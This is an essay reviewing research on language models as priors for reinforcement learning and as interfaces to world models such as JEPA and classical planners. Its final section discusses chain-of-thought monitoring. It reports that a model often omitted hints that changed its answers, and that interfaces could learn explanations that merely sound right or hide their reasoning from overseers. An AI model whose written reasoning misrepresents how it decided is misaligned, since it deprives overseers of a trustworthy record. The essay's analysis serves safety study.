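In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) borrows the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. He argues that using human text isn't a mistake just because the supply is limited, since an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without fossil fuel. Patel expects that someone will eventually find a method that needs no initial knowledge and beats everything before it, but he doesn't conclude that the first artificial general intelligence must work that way.

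On AlphaGo, Patel argued that human data are not necessarily harmful but stop helping much at a large enough scale. He noted that AlphaZero used far more computation than AlphaGo. His reading of the Go results is more careful than Sutton's, because the matches never separated any harm done by the human games from the effects of other differences between the programs.

His main evidence is that developers have used reinforcement learning to get LLMs to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications. He thinks nobody could have achieved this from scratch, "or at least we don't know how to do that yet". That qualification matters because people could have said the same about Go before 2017.

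Patel conceded a good deal to Sutton as well. An LLM learns at most about one bit of information from a pass-or-fail reward, even if the attempt took tens of thousands of tokens. The exact average depends on the chance of success:

information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt that can only succeed or fail yields an average of one bit of information when the probability of success is 0.5, and 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. When it is one in a million, the system needs about 47,000 attempts to get a single bit. A good prior therefore makes each attempt both more likely to succeed and more informative. Animals learn much more from what they see and hear than they could from success or failure alone, and Patel agreed that future systems will have to as well. If LLMs reach general intelligence first, he expects the systems they then build to follow Sutton's vision.

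### Yao's case for priors

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, makes the strongest claim for prior knowledge in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the prior knowledge an agent starts with. He writes that researchers spent decades on algorithms and later focused more on environments, but that nearly all their experiments started from scratch. He now thinks prior knowledge may matter most.

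Yao's main example is OpenAI's early history. The company built collections of games and web tasks for agents to practise on, hoping to turn the whole digital world into a training environment. It succeeded with Dota and a robotic hand, but never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and what an agent learned in one domain did not carry over to others. According to Yao, these agents lacked the common sense and language that GPT-2 and GPT-3 acquired from text.

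Yao also admits that a language prior alone was not enough. In 2019 he trained an agent based on GPT-2 to play text adventures. It took millions of steps to improve at a single game, and its skill did not transfer to new ones. He argues that people do better because they can think before they act. A player might reason that a dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon is probably in a locked box, and that the box must be in the cabinet.

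Yao argues that pretraining provides the experience that makes thinking useful to an agent. In theory, allowing an agent to think should make learning harder, because there are endless possible thoughts and most are useless. Yao compares this to choosing between boxes when only one contains a million dollars. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average with two boxes and $1,000,000/n with n boxes, which approaches nothing as empty boxes are added. But a player who has seen many similar boxes doesn't choose at random. If experience gives her a 30 per cent chance of finding the right one, her choice is worth $300,000 on average, however many empty boxes there are.

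Yao's argument is plausible, but he took part in the history he describes. OpenAI's later agents also had larger networks and more computation than its early ones, so we can't tell from their success how much the prior contributed. Yao says he cannot yet fully explain why reasoning helps agents generalise.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reasoning models allow a more direct test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero. Developers had usually trained a model on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning, using the GRPO algorithm, directly to its pretrained base model. R1-Zero earned rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

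R1-Zero was much less of a fresh start than AlphaGo Zero. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code, and could already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some of the web pages the model was trained on contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a separate stage of imitating worked solutions is optional, but it is not evidence that a system can do without human text.

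R1-Zero also mixed languages, and its output was hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the network on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. A prior can help make a system intelligible to people, as well as helping it reach the first correct answer.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what an LLM already knows, the LLM is both the later system's starting point and the limit of what it can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods then in use. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1, but the base models overtook the trained ones when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems,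 a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version at k = 128.

Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent. Training has made the model more reliable but narrower, much as self-play narrowed AlphaGo's choice of moves.

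Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. In a single experiment, adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably, which is some evidence against the view that such a penalty preserves the base model's variety.

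Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, instead raised the whole curve, so the smaller model could solve problems that its base could not. DeepSeek had similarly found that a model with 32 billion weights scored 47 per cent on AIME after reinforcement learning and 73 per cent after training on R1's solutions. This suggests that an LLM might help a successor more through the text it produces than through its weights.

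*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues on a smaller scale. It tested 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But it succeeded in about 24 per cent of single attempts, so these problems had never been very hard for it.

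Saying that an ability was "already in the base model" is also a weak claim if it means only that the model gave the right answer some probability. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network, with random weights, gave every legal move some probability, so in that sense it already contained every game it later played. Whether an ability counts as new depends on how rare it was before training, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain the right answer given enough attempts.

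### Evidence that it can

In several later experiments, models exceeded their apparent limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tapes they carry. They invented a new notation for the puzzles so that the model could not have seen it in pretraining. A model with four billion weights failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle in one family.

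Ordinary pass-or-fail training produced no improvement, as the GRPO formula predicts, so Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a solution passed. This soon stopped helping, and the model still solved almost no problems completely. They then switched to pass-or-fail rewards. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, until the model suddenly found the right strategy and learned to solve practically every problem of that type. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder or combined versions of what they had practised but did badly on problems that needed a quite different idea.

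In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled everything their model learned before reinforcement learning, so they could see exactly what was new afterwards. They trained a transformer from scratch on artificial strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter, and it was rewarded only if that letter was correct. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time was too long to fit in the space allowed.

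During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine rules. It turned "bae" directly into "a", a step it had not been taught, instead of going through "bc". On the two hardest groups of problems, the pretrained model solved none of 32, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The researchers compared this with a method that only imitates the model's own successful attempts. That method learned faster at first and then stalled. Imitation copies the whole of a successful attempt, including any invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that often appear in them.

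But the model learned to combine steps only if its pretraining had included suitable chains of simple ones. The experiment therefore supports a middle position, in which a prior supplies the parts and reinforcement learning can assemble them into something the starting model almost never produced. Abdulsalam and his co-authors found a similar effect in a real LLM that simplified logic circuits.

Cai and colleagues instead used a teacher's worked solutions to problems that a model solved only rarely, or not at all in 256 attempts. In each round, they gave the model solutions to just 20 of these problems before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the base model's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone, because the model also received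 the teacher's solutions.

Yue and colleagues therefore seem to be right about a common kind of training, but the limit they found is not permanent. In each of the successful experiments, something helped the system reach its first success, such as partial credit, a few worked solutions or pretraining on the right pieces. A starting model limits what a system can learn next, but that limit moves as the system learns.

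### How much pretraining is enough?

A language model might need much less text than today's LLMs receive to serve as starting knowledge. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested this by training a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and starting reinforcement learning from copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2 to 18 per cent in the best of four runs, though some of the others did not improve. After about 10 billion tokens the results became stable, and with one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual method of training on worked solutions first and then using reinforcement learning.

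On MATH, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning improved every copy but never caught up with training on worked solutions. The pretraining text was also favourable, since 20 per cent of it was high-quality mathematics. A small amount of well-chosen starting knowledge may therefore be enough for easy problems, while harder ones still benefit from human examples.

The experiment also helps explain why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions. Both rose when the model had not seen the solutions, because it had more left to discover.

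### The Era of Experience

In April 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argued in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI was running out of high-quality human data in important fields and that imitation could not take it beyond what people already know. They described an alternative in which future agents would learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own actions and observations. Their rewards would come from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, instead of a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible.

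Silver and Sutton also warned that a system trained to reason like people may inherit their mistakes. A model trained on the thought of an earlier century might have explained the world by spirits, and one trained later might have used Newton's mechanics. Either would have needed experiments to discover what was wrong. This is a good argument for contact with the real world, but it doesn't show that a system should start with no beliefs, since Einstein had learned Newton's mechanics before he replaced it.

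One of the essay's main examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through its own practice. Because it began with human proofs, AlphaProof is better evidence for Patel's position than for starting without human knowledge.

Some priors already come from sources other than human text. The rewriting model of 2026 learned only from artificial strings, and the table-predicting network TabPFN learned from artificial tables. Both are narrow, and people designed the processes that generated their data. Nobody knows how to generate artificial data that would prepare a system for office work or biology.

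Sutton's idea of copying knowledge from one agent to the next could eventually reduce the need for human-written text. The first agent might start from an LLM and learn for years in laboratories or workplaces. The next could learn from that agent's records without training on human-written text itself. This second agent would contain no LLM, although the first agent might have needed one to start.

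## Would language models remain as the interface to other systems?

LLMs could well remain as the interface to a system that plans better than they do but cannot use language, though nobody has yet shown such a system outside narrow tasks. In the leading systems of late 2026, the LLM makes the plan and calls other programs as needed, so it directs those programs rather than translating for them.

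### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of having something other than a language model control the overall system. He thinks intelligence depends on a world model, which he defines as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow (quoted in Brown University, 2026). For example, someone about to pull a tablecloth from under a full glass can picture the spill and decide not to pull.

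According to the summary in Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026), LeCun argues that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy physical world. On another podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he argued that the hardest problem in AI is reaching a dog's intelligence rather than a person's. Dogs have no language, so on this view language is a late addition to intelligence.

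Yann LeCun still sees uses for LLMs. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are becoming "really good at generating code", but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has also suggested a lasting role for them, similar to that of Wernicke's and Broca's areas in the brain. In the textbook account, Wernicke's area turns speech into meaning and Broca's area turns thoughts into speech. An LLM would likewise turn a request into an abstract representation, and turn a world model's conclusions back into text.

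There is some evidence that human brains handle language separately from some kinds of reasoning. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men could not reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, in which the order of the numbers matters. So adults can do some kinds of reasoning without much grammar. But all three men had learned arithmetic before they lost their language, and the layout of the brain is a weak guide to how engineers should build a machine.

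### How a joint embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's design for a world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input such as a picture. Training on video goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns the part of the video that the network may see into an embedding.
2. A second encoder turns the hidden part, such as the next second, into another embedding.
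3. A predictor tries to calculate the second embedding from the first. If the model is meant for planning, the predictor also receives the action that somebody took.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the distance between the predicted embedding and the real one.

The predictor never has to generate the missing image, so the encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But if the encoders give every input the same embedding, such as a row of zeros, every prediction is perfect even though the model has learned nothing. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) describes this collapse as the central difficulty in training a JEPA. One remedy, SIGReg, penalizes embeddings for deviating from a bell-shaped distribution that spreads equally in every direction. Researchers have used it to train LeWorldModel, a world model for control, directly from pixels.

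To plan, the program encodes the present picture and a picture of the goal. It then applies the predictor repeatedly to a proposed series of actions a₀, a₁, …:

z₀ = E(present picture), zₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ)

After H steps it compares the result with the goal, and it looks for the actions that minimise:

‖z_H − E(goal picture)‖

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the goal is at (3, 1). Three candidate plans lead to (3, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 1), which are 1, 1.41 and 2 away from the goal, so the program chooses the first plan. A robot usually carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then takes a new picture and plans again. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning to a person.

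The predictor works from its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up over a long plan. LeCun criticizes LLMs for the same problem. Taking a new picture after each action corrects many of these errors, much as reading an error message helps an LLM agent correct its program.

V-JEPA 2, the video model that plans robot movements without an LLM, is the best-known example of this kind of planning. Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), whose group at Meta includes LeCun, acknowledge in *VL-JEPA* that such work "remains limited to narrow domains like mazes or robotic pick-and-place".

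### Attaching language to a JEPA

VL-JEPA is the closest system to LeCun's interface that anyone has measured. It answers questions about pictures and videos. V-JEPA 2 encodes the video, and a predictor computes the embedding of the answer from the video embedding and the question. During training, a text encoder supplies the embedding of the correct answer as the target. A small decoder turns the predicted embedding into words only when text is needed.

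Chen and colleagues give the example of asking what will happen if someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right, but they have no words in common, so a model that predicts tokens has to learn both wordings. A good text encoder gives the two answers nearby embeddings, so a model that predicts embeddings has only one target.

To test whether this helps, the group trained VL-JEPA and an ordinary vision-language model on the same data with the same video encoder. After 500,000 examples they were about equal. After 15 million, VL-JEPA scored 14.8 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match human ones, and the ordinary model scored 7.1. Given five guesses at the activity in a video, VL-JEPA included the right one 41.0 per cent of the time and the ordinary model 27.2 per cent. VL-JEPA also had half as many weights to train. The comparison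 is fair but short. The full VL-JEPA was trained on two billion examples in its first stage alone, and the ordinary model might have caught up with longer training.

Keeping the decoder separate also saves work. On 218 videos averaging six minutes, VL-JEPA produced words only when the embedding changed substantially. It did as well with one description every 2.85 seconds as with one every second at fixed intervals, or about 126 descriptions per video instead of 360.

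The group also tested whether VL-JEPA understands actions. Given pictures from before and after an event, it had to choose which of four video clips showed what had happened. It was right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the best vision-language model in the comparison, which has 72 billion weights, and 52.0 per cent for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o and the other LLMs had to work from another model's written captions of the clips, and all of them were old by the end of 2026. On four sets of questions about images, VL-JEPA did better than many older models and worse than the best ones, and it only had to pick from a list of possible answers. Chen and colleagues do not present it as a general replacement for models that generate tokens, because those models are better at reasoning, using tools and acting as agents.

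VL-JEPA was also built partly from language models. Its predictor started from eight layers of Meta's Llama 3, and its text encoder from Google's EmbeddingGemma. The Llama weights mattered little. Training the predictor from random weights instead lowered accuracy on image questions by 1.9 points but slightly improved classification and retrieval. This comparison used short training runs, but it suggests that the language knowledge VL-JEPA needs is mostly in the text encoder.

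### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI, to develop world models. AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that a company starting from fundamental research would not release a product in three months. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that AMI had neither a product nor a research result in its own name at the time. Several of VL-JEPA's researchers have joined AMI, but they did that work at Meta.

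AMI had little more to show publicly by the autumn. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat told a conference panel the company was still in a research phase, and later wrote that it planned no announcements about products or dates. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that the silence is strategic, since revealing a target market invites competitors. That may be true, but outsiders still have nothing to evaluate.

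Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put a study online on 29 October, claiming that a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times as large. The study is probably *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which includes a model with 109 million weights. An LLM with 72 billion weights would be 660 times as large.

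That paper measures how far two networks, such as one trained on text and one trained on images, agree about which items are alike. One group of its models averaged 0.168 when compared with an image network called DINOv2, while LLMs scored between 0.09 and 0.16. Compared with a different family of image networks, the same group only matched the best LLM. The paper treats some other differences from LLMs as noise. In its clearest result, a JEPA beat next-token prediction when both learned from the same texts. This is encouraging for the training method, but agreeing with an image network doesn't show that a model can predict what will happen when a robot pushes a cup.

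### An LLM in front of a planner

Researchers have tested the interface idea more directly with classical planners, symbolic programs that search for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Suppose a green block is on a blue block, a red block stands beside them on the table, and somebody asks a robot to put the red block on the blue one. The LLM translates the request into a formal problem:

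- Start: on(green, blue), on-table(blue), on-table(red), clear(green), clear(red), hand-empty
- Goal: on(red, blue)

The planner also has a list of possible actions. For example, the robot can stack x on y only if it is holding x and nothing is on y. Afterwards x is on y, y is no longer clear and the hand is empty. The planner can't stack red on blue immediately, because green is in the way. It searches through the possible moves and finds the shortest plan:

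1. Lift green off blue.
2. Put green on the table.
3. Pick up red.
4. Stack red on blue.

The LLM then tells the user that the robot will move the green block out of the way first.

Bo Liu and colleagues built this arrangement in *LLM+P* (2023), using GPT-4 and the planner Fast Downward. It solved 18 of 20 block-stacking problems, while GPT-4 alone solved no more than six. But people had written the list of available actions, and GPT-4 had a worked example to follow. Without the example, the combination solved nothing. It also failed on problems about painting floor tiles, largely because GPT-4 left out facts such as which tiles were next to each other.

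Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave the LLM a different role in their 2024 LLM-Modulo framework, where it proposes a complete plan, programs called critics check the plan, and the LLM tries again with their objections in its prompt. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of block-stacking problems. When the researchers disguised the same problems by renaming the actions and objects, it solved only about 10 per cent. In related work on colouring maps and graphs, Kambhampati's group found that the content of the objections hardly mattered. Most of the benefit came from trying repeatedly until the checker accepted an answer.

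### When the translation is wrong

Even a perfect planner solves the wrong problem if the LLM misstates the task. Suppose the LLM swaps the blocks and writes the goal as on(blue, red). The planner again finds a four-step plan, and every step is valid. If the LLM instead omits the green block and lists blue as clear, the plan has only two steps, and the robot pushes the red block into the green one. The planner cannot detect either mistake, because its only information about the blocks is what the LLM wrote.

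In *Planetarium* (2025), Max Zuo and colleagues measured how often language models mistranslate problems into the language that planners use. About 96 per cent of GPT-4o's translations followed the rules of the language and 94 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 25 per cent described the problem in the original text. In roughly 70 per cent of cases, a planner would have produced a plan for a different problem. Some of those plans might have worked anyway, and current models probably translate much better than GPT-4o. Still, the large gap between solvable and correct translations means that checking whether a translation runs is a poor test of whether it is right. Mathematicians had the same trouble in 2026 with Lean code that did not match the proof it was supposed to verify.

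As a precaution, a program can translate the formal problem back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. This works for a problem with three blocks, but it would work less well for a delivery schedule with 5,000 facts, because few people would read to the end.

Replacing the planner with a JEPA does not remove the problem, because a text encoder can also lose the meaning of a request. Chen and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences, two that described the same picture in different words and one that changed a detail. The encoder passed if it gave the two matching sentences the most similar embeddings, which would happen a third of the time by chance. VL-JEPA's encoder passed 90 per cent of the time when the third sentence named a different object. It passed only 42 per cent of the time when the third sentence swapped two objects, as in "red on blue" and "blue on red",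 and 36 per cent of the time on a separate test of spatial descriptions. The other encoders in the comparison did worse on both. A person who reads a formal language can at least see such a swap, which they could not do by looking at the 1,536 numbers in an embedding.

### LLMs that do the planning themselves

The case for LLM+P was that LLMs could not plan, which is much less true than it was in 2023. In 2024 Kambhampati's own group found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 98 per cent of their standard block-stacking problems without a planner. It solved 53 per cent of the disguised versions and about 24 per cent of a set that needed 20 to 40 steps.

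A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave GPT-5 problems based on an international planning competition. It solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Renaming everything in the problems still hurt its results, but less than it had hurt earlier models. Planners keep some advantages, since LAMA's plans are valid by construction and it runs cheaply on an ordinary processor. But we can no longer justify using them by saying that LLMs fail without them.

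LLMs also write programs and prove theorems, and they decide when to run code or use a proof checker. Some companies now use one LLM to direct others. Meta sells a cheap model, Muse Ember, for repetitive tasks, and PYMNTS describes it as doing the grunt work while a bigger model plans. If a future world model were another tool, an LLM agent could use it to predict what would happen if the robot pulled the cloth, and then choose an action itself. The LLM would remain the interface and also direct the system.

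LeCun replies that in programming and mathematics, the reasoning is done in language itself. A program or a proof states everything relevant in symbols. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs* describes his architecture as essential for systems that have to work "beyond the substrate of language", such as robots and industrial machinery. By this standard even block-stacking is a language task, because the puzzle is fully described in words. By contrast, the roboticist Martin Hebert says in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) that picking up a real mug involves geometry, the motion of the hand and contact with the cup, which he calls much more complex than predicting the next word.

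This is a reasonable reply to evidence from mathematics, but a less reasonable one to evidence from robotics, such as Claude Fable 5.2's results with a simulated robot. LeCun could point out that current models learn from images as well as text. But if he counted any model that learns from images as a world model, his claim about LLMs would no longer apply to the systems people use.

The language model and the world model may also merge. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a world model that learned from text, images, video and 3D scenes together, so it can take a written instruction without a separate LLM. *ER-JEPA* (2026) starts from the language side and builds on a method that trains a language model to predict embeddings as well as the next token. In both cases, a single network handles language and models the world, so it doesn't need an interface between separate components.

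### What people could read

At present, people can learn something about how an LLM reached a decision by reading the text it writes before answering. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this is valuable for safety and easy to lose. On a hard enough task, a transformer needs its own text as working memory, so it has to write out some of its reasoning, where a person or another program may notice a plan to cheat.

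The reasoning a language model writes out is already an imperfect record of how it reaches an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint changed its answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that further training could make the text less informative, and that architectures that reason in internal representations could remove the need for it. Chen and colleagues write that reasoning in discrete text may limit speed and performance, and they hope VL-JEPA will be a foundation for reasoning in embeddings instead.

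In an interface of the kind LeCun describes, the language model would describe reasoning that took place outside it. VL-JEPA's decoder, for instance, receives only the predicted embedding, so it can put the prediction into words but has no information about why the predictor made it. If developers also trained such an interface to explain decisions, it might learn to give explanations that merely sound right.

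Something like this can happen in people. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. He showed one patient's right hemisphere a snowy scene and the left, which controls speech, a chicken's claw. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. Asked why, the patient said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, but it confidently explained the choice.

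How much an interface hides depends on the system behind it. People can inspect a classical planner's steps, and a simple program can check each one against the list of actions, so LLM+P is easier to audit than an LLM that plans by itself. A JEPA is much harder to inspect, though developers could decode its predictions at each step of a plan and compare them with what the robot's camera then records.

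LeCun claims a different safety advantage. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he says people can give such systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". Having the goal in one known place is an advantage, because nobody can point to where an LLM's goals are stored. But the program minimises a distance between embeddings, and that distance may leave out things people care about. If the embeddings don't record whether a glass is full, a plan that spills the water scores as well as one that doesn't. The interface could then correctly report that the robot had moved the glass to the right place, even though the water had spilled.
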